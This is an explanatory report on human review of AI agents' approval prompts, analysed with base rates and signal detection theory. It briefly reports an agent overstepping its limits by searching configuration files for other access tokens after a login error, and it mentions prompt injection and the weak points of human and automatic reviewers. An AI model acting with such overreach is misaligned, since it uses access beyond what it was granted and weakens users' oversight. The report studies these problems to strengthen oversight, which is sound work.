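# Human approval of mostly harmless AI agent actions: base rates, signal detection and attention

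## Approval prompts and the four possible outcomes

Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling an outside service or sending a message to another agent. Many agents ask a person for permission before certain actions. These requests are called approval prompts. Each prompt covers one specific action, which the person allows or refuses before it runs, so it gives them a last chance to stop a mistake. Almost every request is harmless, but the person still has to notice the rare one that should be refused.

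Coding agents are the standard case. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public interface for developers, and products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have millions of users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents work. The user starts the agent in a project folder and gives it a task. The language model proposes an action, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. The harness runs commands with the user's privileges, so an unrestricted agent can read, change or delete whatever the user can. The approval prompt appears after the model proposes an action and before the harness carries it out.

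### What the person sees

A prompt in Claude Code describes the action and shows the exact command. *Configure permissions*, a page of Anthropic's manual for the product, gives an example with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no. If the user approves, the command runs and the model receives the output. If the user refuses, the command does not run. The agent then normally stops until the user gives it something else to do, but if the user typed a reason with the refusal, the agent receives the reason and continues.

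An approval prompt may contain very little information about what a command will do. Suppose an agent working on a program in the Rust language asks to run `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling it. In most projects this is harmless. But suppose an attacker has tampered with one of the outside packages the project relies on. Compiling the project then runs a script in that package, which reads the user's SSH key (a secret file that logs the user in to other machines) and alters the user's terminal settings. Zhong and colleagues use this case to argue that prompts show commands but not their effects. The request is the same in both cases, and a reviewer cannot tell them apart by reading the prompt more carefully, because the evidence is in the package, which the prompt does not show.

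Other harmful requests are easier to spot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer who knew the command and remembered the request could have caught the problem from the text of an approval prompt.

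The same command would have been harmless if the user had wanted to delete the server's branches. A harmful action here is one the user would refuse if they fully understood its effects. Because this definition depends on what the user wants, no list of dangerous commands can fully capture it.

### Where harmful requests come from

Most harmful requests do not involve an attacker. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent might attempt something dangerous. The first is overreach, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other access tokens to use. The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which might have belonged to someone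 else. The third is prompt injection, where text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent towards an attacker's ends. The fourth is a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents misused access to files. They sorted the reports by cause, and one report could have several causes. In 130 reports, the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 of these, went beyond the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde but did not mark the character as literal, so it deleted the user's home folder, which the tilde stands for. Planted instructions played a part in 21 reports. The counts are a better guide to the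 kinds of failure than to how often each one happens, because people publish what alarms or interests them and security researchers publish attacks that they staged.

These failures are rare among all agent actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions on Anthropic's developer interface, a Claude model classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless too, since sending an email to a customer counts as one.

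### What triggers a prompt, and how users avoid it

Most prompts are for harmless actions, also partly because of the rules that trigger them. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where the user reviews actions personally, the agent may read project files without asking. It asks before it edits a file, searches the web or runs a shell command outside a built-in set of read-only commands. Codex starts from a sandbox, an enclosure that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent works freely inside the project folder and asks when it wants to edit files elsewhere or reach the network. Both sets of rules depend on the type of action, the wording of the command or the place it touches, rather than on whether the action is harmful, so a routine test run and a disastrous script can trigger the same prompt.

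Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, and according to the paper, many such requests are mundane network calls or simple scripts. A second AI agent reviewed the 720 and refused 7. Codex then found a safer route in 4 of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other 3. The reviewer, which OpenAI had set up to be cautious, approved about 99% of the requests, though some of its refusals may have been false alarms and it may have let something harmful through.

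Users can avoid reading every prompt in three ways. The narrowest is an allow-rule, which approves in advance every command that fits a pattern. A rule for `npm test` permits little, but a rule for any command that starts with `python` lets the agent run nearly anything, since a Python script can do what the user can do. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had that rule. Bypass modes turn off all prompts. With automatic review, a second model judges each request in place of the user.

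These shortcuts are widespread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users also seem to rely more on such shortcuts as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, newcomers used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%.

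Automatic review has since become the default in Claude Code, where it is called auto mode. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, both in the terminal and in VS Code. The blogger timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, dates this extension to all plans to an update of 25 September. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations with settings for American health-privacy law and those using older models that don't support automatic review. In Codex, as of May 2026, approval requests went to the user by default.

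So people now answer fewer prompts than they did a year ago, but they still answer some. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the automatic reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the requests that still reach them include some of the most consequential ones.

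### Hits, misses and false alarms

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the person either refuses or approves it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The person refuses | The person approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Each rate is a share of one row. The hit rate is the share of harmful prompts that the person refuses, and the miss rate is the share that the person approves, so the two add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that the person refuses. A common mistake in reading approval statistics is to treat these rates as shares of all prompts.

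The approval rate, the share of all prompts that a person approves, is easy to compute from a log. It mixes the two rows. If *p* is the base rate (the share of prompts that are for harmful actions), *M* the miss rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *pM*.

When *p* is tiny, the last term all but vanishes. Take 1,000 prompts with one harmful request among them, and compare four reviewers:

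| Reviewer | Approval rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the harmful request | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses the harmful request and 29 harmless ones | 97.0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Refuses 30 harmless requests and approves the harmful one | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% |

If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and someone who never looks approves 100%, a difference of one click per thousand prompts. Two people can both approve 97% of prompts even though one always stops the harmful action and the other never does. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's users in August 2026 and took it as a sign that many of them click by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve even more. Measuring misses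 requires knowing which prompts were harmful.

### A running example

A single set of round numbers makes it possible to follow the effect of rarity from one question to the next.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Actions the agent takes | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 1 |
| Actions that trigger a prompt | about 1,000, the harmful one included |
| Time to read one prompt | 20 seconds |
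| Cost of refusing a harmless action | 1 minute |
| Cost of approving the harmful action | 100 minutes |

One of the 10,000 actions is harmful, and it is among the 1,000 that trigger a prompt, so the base rate *p* among prompts is 0.1%. A miss rate of 40% means a 40% chance of approving that action. The example assumes that approving a prompt unread, without gathering any evidence about the particular request, takes no time, and that the only loss from a correct decision is the time spent reading.

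The example's prompt rate of one action in ten is realistic, since the rate in OpenAI's snapshot was 7.2%. The single harmful action is a guess, and nobody has a firm count for ordinary work. The example also makes the generous assumption that the harmful action triggers a prompt. If the filter let it through without one, the base rate of harmful actions among the prompts would be lower.

Twenty seconds is enough to read a short command and recall the agent's task, but not to open a script and trace its effects, let alone inspect the packages used by a `cargo build`. The minute allowed for a false alarm covers the interruption and the agent's search for another way to do the job.

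The 100 minutes represent moderate harm, such as an afternoon's work that someone has to restore from a backup. Actual losses vary widely. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 31% described an easy recovery, 29% a laborious one, and 40% a loss that was at least partly permanent. Published reports tend to describe dramatic incidents, so those shares probably overstate the typical damage. But 100 minutes is far too low for a leaked password or a wiped production database, so the harm assumed for a miss is the first assumption to change when applying the example to more dangerous work.

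## The base rate among prompts

In the running example, one of 1,000 prompts is a harmful request. That proportion depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful and on which actions the permission rule holds for approval. The rule triggers a prompt when an action has a certain outward feature, such as a connection to the network. Many harmless actions have the same feature, so most prompts are false alarms. Researchers who study alarms call the share of alarms that are true the positive predictive value. The base rate among prompts, *p*, is the positive predictive value of the permission rule.

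### Calculating the base rate

The calculation needs three quantities:

- *π* is the share of all the agent's actions that are harmful.
- *h* is the rule's hit rate, the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt.
- *f* is the rule's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that trigger a prompt.

Both *h* and *f* describe the rule, while the person's own hit and false alarm rates describe how they respond once the prompt is on the screen.

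If the agent takes *N* actions, π*N* of them are harmful and (1 − π)*N* are harmless. The rule prompts on π*hN* of the harmful ones and (1 − π)*fN* of the harmless ones. Dividing the harmful prompts by all the prompts cancels the *N* and leaves

*p* = π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for calculating how probable something is given new evidence. Here the evidence is that a prompt appeared.

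In the running example, π is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the rule prompts on every harmful action and on 10% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions, the user sees 1 prompt for a harmful action and about 1,000 for harmless ones, so *p* is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a narrower rule prompts on 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The user then sees an average of 0.9 prompts for harmful actions and 100 for harmless ones, and *p* rises to about 1 in 112. The user answers about a tenth as many prompts, and each is about nine times as likely to be for a harmful action. But a harmful action now has a 10% chance of running without a prompt, so the user gets no chance to reject it.

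Real rules let some harmful actions through. For example, a Codex agent that overwrites a week of unsaved work in the project folder triggers no prompt.

If harmful and harmless actions are equally likely to trigger a rule, *h* equals *f* and the formula reduces to *p* = π. The actions the rule sends to the user for approval are then no more likely to be harmful than actions picked at random.

### Why false alarms matter most when harm is rare

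The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the ratio of harmful prompts to harmless ones:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = π / (1 − π) × *h* / *f*.

The odds of harm among prompts equal the odds among all actions multiplied by *h*/*f*. Doubling *h* has the same effect as halving *f*, but a rule that already catches half of all harmful actions can at most double its hit rate, whereas its false-alarm rate could fall a thousandfold. The table takes π as 1 in 10,000.

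| Harmless actions that trigger a prompt (*f*) | Prompts per 10,000 actions, if the rule catches every harmful action | Base rate *p*, if the rule catches every harmful action | Base rate *p*, if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 2,001 |
| 1% | 101 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 201 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |

Half the prompts are for harmful actions only when *f* falls to about π, which here means stopping one harmless action in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half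 of what it flags is within the rules.

The formula also implies that *p* falls as agents improve. If an improved model attempts a tenth as many harmful actions and the rule stays the same, the number of prompts barely changes, but *p* drops from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The user is safer overall but has even less reason to expect the next prompt to be harmful.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

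Computer security had this problem long before AI agents did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines programs that scan a network's logs and raise an alarm when activity resembles a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging evidence for something without considering how common that thing is.

Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. Likewise, if one agent action in 10,000 is harmful and a permission rule prompts on 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, only about 1% of its prompts will be for harmful actions.

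For the security case, Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion touches about ten records, so the day's log divides into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. There is then about one false alarm a day against two true ones, and 66% of alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real.

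Axelsson then compared these requirements with published tests of detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than one in 100,000. Axelsson estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms from such systems would be genuine. At one in a thousand, an operator would face the same odds as the user in the running example.

Axelsson assumed the million records and the two intrusions, and called the underlying probabilities subjective. Nobody had tested how security staff cope with false alarms, so Axelsson relied on research in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. The arithmetic doesn't depend on any of this. If anything, it is less favorable to permission rules, because engineers can design and tune an intrusion detector to tell intrusions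 from normal traffic, while a permission rule isn't designed to judge harm.

Similar results hold wherever the danger is rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, calculated the posterior probability of a collision, which is the probability of a collision once the alarm has sounded. Crashes are so uncommon that this probability can be quite low even when the device detects nearly all of them and rarely sounds a false alarm. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, make the same point about warning devices in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) partly blame designers, who often ignore the base rate when they decide how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed events. In their account, false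 alarms are a common reason people stop using automated aids.

### How people respond to alarms that are mostly false

People tend to stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, trace it to Breznitz, who wrote about the psychology of false alarms in the early 1980s. Axelsson cites an earlier example, a 1948 security text that advises intruders to tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to its false alarms.

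Someone who hears an alarm can act on it, ignore it, or check whether it is true. Similarly, someone who sees an approval prompt can refuse outright, approve without reading, or read before deciding. Many of the early alarm experiments did not let people check, so they show how people respond when they have only the alarm's track record to go on.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-control task and sounded alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

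Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter of them gets 62.5% of decisions right, while a person who ignores every alarm gets 75% right. Matching does catch a quarter of the real dangers, which may be why people like it. But with approval prompts, where *p* is 0.1%, a matcher would refuse one prompt in 1,000 at random and would approve a harmful one 99.9% of the time.

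Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly to warnings when at least 39% were true, and clearly more slowly when only 25% were.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the most useful experiments for approval prompts, because in three of the four, participants could check whether the alarm was right. The 256 participants, recruited as students, ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers of faulty product while they worked on something else, such as ordering supplies. The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of containers that were faulty varied. By the formula above, the alarm is right 10% of the time when about 5% of containers are faulty, and 90% of the time when about 82% are. Participants practised on 100 containers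 and then learned exactly how reliable the alarm was.

When nine alarms in ten were false, the four experiments came out like this:

| Participants in the whole experiment | Time to check one alarm | Other tasks | What people mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | One | Ignored the alarm; by the second half they acted on about 16% |
| 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked nearly every alarm |
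| 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked the alarm |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored the alarm |

The second row surprised the experimenters, who had expected people to check alarms that were right about half the time and ignore alarms that were nearly always wrong. Instead people kept checking the nearly always wrong ones too, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. They did this even though the scoring penalized a miss and a false alarm equally. Participants were also much more willing to act on an alarm that was right 90% of the time without checking it than to ignore one that was wrong 90% of the time, though the risk of error is the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people feel worse about a mistake made by ignoring a warning than about one made by obeying it.

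Adding a third task undid much of this. Three of the twelve participants in that condition ignored more than 90% of the alarms. When 30% of the alarms were true, however, checking was still the most common response, even with the extra task.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled experiments on automated aids and found that as the predictive value of alarms fell, people complied blindly less often (slope 0.74) and checked the alarms more often (slope −0.52). So people do not simply ignore alarms that are mostly false, provided they have a way to check them and time to do it.

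How far this applies to approval prompts is uncertain. Someone who does other work while an agent runs seems more like a participant with three tasks than one with two. The checks in the simulated plant also always gave the right answer, whereas reading a prompt for `cargo build` may not reveal a tampered package. The most important difference is that even the least reliable alarm in these experiments was right one time in ten, while only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in the running example.

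*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton and colleagues, found that a low share of true alarms did not hurt detection, but that the pace of alarms affected it. People looked for target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of a stream, with a new alarm every one, four or eight seconds. Even 2% is 20 times the base rate in the running example, so the study leaves open what happens at lower rates. It is still a reason to treat the number and speed of prompts as a burden separate from their predictive value.

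### Severity and refusals are different quantities

The base rate *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, regardless of how much damage each would do. If a miss in the running example wasted 10,000 minutes instead of 100, *p* would still be 0.1%. An agent with access to a company's live database can do far more damage than one working on a hobby project, but its requests need not be harmful more often, and may be harmful less often if the people who set it up gave it tighter instructions. An agent that keeps trying to rename files in a way its user dislikes may have a base rate of 5% and never waste more than a minute of anyone's time. A prompt deserves more care when the possible damage is greater, but greater damage doesn't make that care more likely to find a harmful request.

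Like the approval rate, the refusal rate mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it is not the base rate. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts and, in August 2026, 97%, so they refused about 7% or 3%. If the base rate was 0.1%, at most one in 70 refusals stopped something harmful at the 7% refusal rate, and at most one in 30 at the 3% rate. The rest were false alarms. But a refusal rate of about 7% would also result from a base rate of 5%, if users missed 60% of harmful requests and refused about 5% of harmless ones. The refusal rate alone sets no lower or upper limit on *p*. Pinterest's experience gives some support to this caution, since Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence of rule-breaking content there correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users.

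### What nobody has measured

No public data show the true share of harmful prompts in ordinary use. The 290 incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many prompts or actions they came from. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions doesn't measure this share either, because it doesn't account for what the user wanted.

OpenAI's snapshot comes closest to measuring the base rate. Its automatic reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests, or just under 1%, but this share can differ from the base rate because the reviewer can make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for a labeller's mistakes, which is to subtract its false-alarm rate from the share it flagged, then divide by the difference between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. If OpenAI's reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and never refuses a harmless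 one, the base rate in the snapshot is about 1 in 93. If it catches the same 90% but wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, the base rate is about 1 in 190. If it wrongly refuses 1%, which is quite possible for such a cautious reviewer, all seven refusals could easily be mistakes and the estimate falls to zero.

Measuring the base rate directly would require a large random sample of prompts and a judge who knew both what each action did and what the user wanted. If the base rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no harmful request, and finding none in 3,000 prompts would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. The measured rate would also be an average across different kinds of prompts. For example, if 900 of 1,000 prompts were for routine test runs, none of them harmful, and the one harmful request was among the other 100, all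 deletions, the base rate would be zero for test runs and 1% for deletions.

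## Sensitivity and criterion

The base rate describes the requests. A person's decisions about them depend on how well the evidence in a prompt separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and on how much evidence the person wants before refusing. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) is the classic statement of the theory and draws heavily on experiments in which listeners tried to hear faint tones in noise. Researchers now use the theory to study airport screeners, radiologists and memory.

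### Two overlapping distributions

The theory represents how suspicious a prompt looks to a person as a single number, *x*. Harmless requests vary on this scale, since deleting a temporary folder looks more alarming than listing its contents, and harmful requests vary too. In the standard model, *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group, with the same standard deviation in both. The harmful curve lies further to the right, but the two overlap, so some harmless requests look worse than some harmful ones.

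The scale has no natural units, so we can set the mean of the harmless curve to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The mean of the harmful curve is then d′ ("d-prime"), the reviewer's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. If d′ is 2, a reviewer who saw one harmful and one harmless request side by side would pick out the harmful one 92% of the time.

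Approval prompts arrive one at a time, so the reviewer needs a cutoff. This is the criterion, *k*. The reviewer refuses when *x* is above *k* and approves when it is below. The hit rate *H* is the part of the harmful curve to the right of *k*, and the false alarm rate *F* is the part of the harmless curve to the right of *k*:

*H* = Φ(d′ − *k*) and *F* = Φ(−*k*),

where Φ(*y*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *y*.

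With d′ at 2 and the criterion halfway between the two means, at *k* = 1, the reviewer refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Moving the criterion up to 2 cuts false alarms to 2.3% but also cuts hits to 50%. Moving it down to 0 raises hits to 98% and false alarms to 50%. A high criterion is strict in that the reviewer needs strong evidence of harm before refusing, and so refuses few requests. Moving the criterion improves one rate and worsens the other, so only a higher d′ can improve both at once.

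### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion is the one that minimizes the average cost of mistakes. It follows from Bayes' theorem, in the same odds form that gave the base rate among prompts. Once the reviewer has seen evidence *x*, the odds that the request is harmful are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *L*(*x*),

where *L*(*x*), the likelihood ratio, is the height of the harmful curve at *x* divided by the height of the harmless curve. A likelihood ratio of 10 means that evidence like this is ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

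Approving costs something only if the request is harmful, and refusing costs something only if it is harmless. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice on average when the odds of harm are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives the rule: refuse when *L*(*x*) is greater than

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives a more general version that also counts the rewards for correct decisions. In the running example, the only loss from a correct decision is reading time, so the two versions give the same result.

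The last step turns β into a position on the evidence scale. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at 0 and the other at d′, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′*x* − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β and solving for *x* gives the best criterion:

*k* = d′/2 + ln β / d′.

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second is the shift from it that accounts for the base rate and the costs. In the running example, β is 999 × 1/100, or 9.99. Its natural logarithm is 2.30, so with a d′ of 2 the best criterion is 1 + 1.15 = 2.15.

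The table repeats the calculation for four base rates, with d′ fixed at 2 and a miss treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Base rate *p* | β | Best criterion *k* | Hit rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.20 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 2.15 | 44% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.99 | 3.30 | 10% | 90% | 0.05% |

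The miss rate climbs from 1.4% to 90% as harmful requests become rarer, even though the reviewer in all four rows is equally skilled, pays full attention and makes the best possible use of the evidence. With these costs, refusing is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 1 in 101, or about 1%. When 10% of requests are harmful, the average request is well above that level, so the reviewer approves only those that look safer than a typical harmless one. When 0.1% are harmful, the evidence has to raise the odds tenfold before refusing makes sense, and 56% of harmful requests don't look suspicious enough to do that.

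A high miss rate on rare harms therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Over the running example's 1,000 prompts, the ideal reviewer loses an average of 72 minutes, 56 to misses and 16 to false alarms. A reviewer who keeps the criterion at the midpoint misses only 16% of harmful requests but wrongly refuses about 159 harmless ones, and loses 174 minutes. Someone who approved everything would lose 100 minutes. These totals exclude reading time. Even for the ideal reviewer, only about one in 37 refusals stops something harmful.

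The best criterion is lower when a miss is more harmful. If a miss in the running example lost 1,000 minutes instead of 100, β would fall to about 1, and the best hit and false alarm rates would be those in the 1% row, 84% and 16%. A tenfold increase in the time lost to a miss almost exactly offsets a tenfold fall in the base rate. If a miss lost 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of full-time work, the best rates would be 98% and 56%, so a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would do best to refuse more than half of all harmless requests.

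The relevant base rate is the one for the kind of request on the screen. Suppose again that 900 of the 1,000 prompts are for routine test runs, none of them harmful, and that the harmful request is one of 100 deletions. A reviewer who applies the 0.1% criterion to everything catches the harmful deletion 44% of the time and raises about 16 false alarms. A reviewer who approves every test run and applies the 1% criterion to deletions also raises about 16 false alarms, but catches the harmful deletion 84% of the time. This assumes that d′ is 2 among the deletions alone. The second reviewer does better because they know which kind of request is riskier, and needs no extra skill at judging any single request.

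Sensitivity matters more when harm is rare, because the best criterion shifts away from the midpoint by ln β divided by d′. In the running example, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1 requires such strong evidence of harm that the reviewer catches less than 4% of harmful requests. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 catches 77% at the best criterion.

### Two ways to reach the same miss rate

Suppose two reviewers take a test that contains many harmful and many harmless requests. Both approve 40% of the harmful requests, but Reviewer A refuses 30% of the harmless ones, while Reviewer B refuses 0.5%.

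Locke and Robinson give the standard formula for calculating sensitivity from such results, d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z*, the inverse of Φ, converts a share of the normal curve back into a position on the scale. The criterion, measured from the harmless mean, is −*z*(*F*).

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.8 | 2.8 |
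| Criterion *k* | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Miss rate if the reviewer moved to 5% false alarms | 81% | 12% |

Reviewer A can hardly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To bring the miss rate down to 12% just by being more careful, A would have to refuse about two thirds of all harmless requests. A needs better evidence, such as a prompt that shows what the command will do. Reviewer B distinguishes the two kinds well but refuses only when nearly certain. By refusing a few more requests, B would catch most of the harmful ones B now misses.

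A, B and a third person who refuses 60% of prompts at random all have a 60% hit rate, though the third has a d′ of zero, so the hit rate alone is not enough to distinguish them. A published hit rate for human reviewers therefore can't be interpreted without a false alarm rate. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same case about research on sustained attention, where a fall in detections can also come from a change in either sensitivity or criterion.

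Estimating both quantities for a real user is difficult because the formula requires a reliable hit rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the user's measured hit rate over those 1,000 prompts is either 0% or 100%, and *z* is infinite for both. Researchers often replace such values with slightly less extreme ones, but the estimate still rests on one observation. They can instead test the user with dozens of harmful requests packed closely together. This can give a fair estimate of d′, but people who notice that harmful requests have become common will lower their criterion, so their miss rate will be lower on the test than at work.

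### People move the criterion too little

People move their criterion in the right direction when base rates or costs change, but usually not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Green and Swets described it in 1966 and suspected that it happens because people are reluctant to give the same answer every time. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015) quotes their explanation that a listener would find it hard to feel responsible while giving the same answers as someone who had taken the earphones off. A person whose job is to review an agent's requests may feel the same about approving every one.

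Kantner and colleagues tested the idea by giving people almost no useful evidence. They showed 112 undergraduates computer-generated people, described some as suspicious, and then asked the students to pick these out from a mixture of old and new figures. The figures looked so alike that the average d′ was 0.13, with 51% hits and 46% false alarms. In some blocks, the instructions stressed that missing a suspicious person was dangerous and that stopping an innocent one was a minor inconvenience. In others, they said that a person wrongly identified would be hunted down and probably injured. With so little evidence, it made sense to give the safe answer nearly every time. The students kept making the error they had been told to avoid, and feedback after each answer reduced it only moderately. Even when the experimenters left out the study phase, leaving nothing to remember, such errors fell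 only modestly.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortfall directly in a larger experiment with 319 people recruited online. Participants saw two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and chose the one with more dots. On some trials a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be right, and on others that a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The optimal shift in the criterion is the same for both cues. The table gives the median shift away from neutral when the cue came before the dots and favored the left side.

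| Cue | Actual shift | Best shift |
|---|---|---|
| One side three times as likely | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| One side worth three times as much | 0.19 | 0.69 |

People shifted their criterion about three quarters of the way to the optimum in response to the odds, and little more than a quarter of the way in response to the rewards. The first figure assumes that the cue was as accurate as stated. The favored side was correct on only 66% of trials, which is odds of two to one, and participants received no feedback from which they could have learned this.

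The shortfall also grows when the evidence is weak. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that people fell further short of the best criterion as image contrast dropped, and that autistic and non-autistic participants did so equally. The formula explains part of this, since a smaller d′ calls for a larger shift. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews experiments in which people received an alert of known reliability and still adjusted their criterion too little. A user who sees an automatic reviewer's warning beside a prompt is in much the same position.

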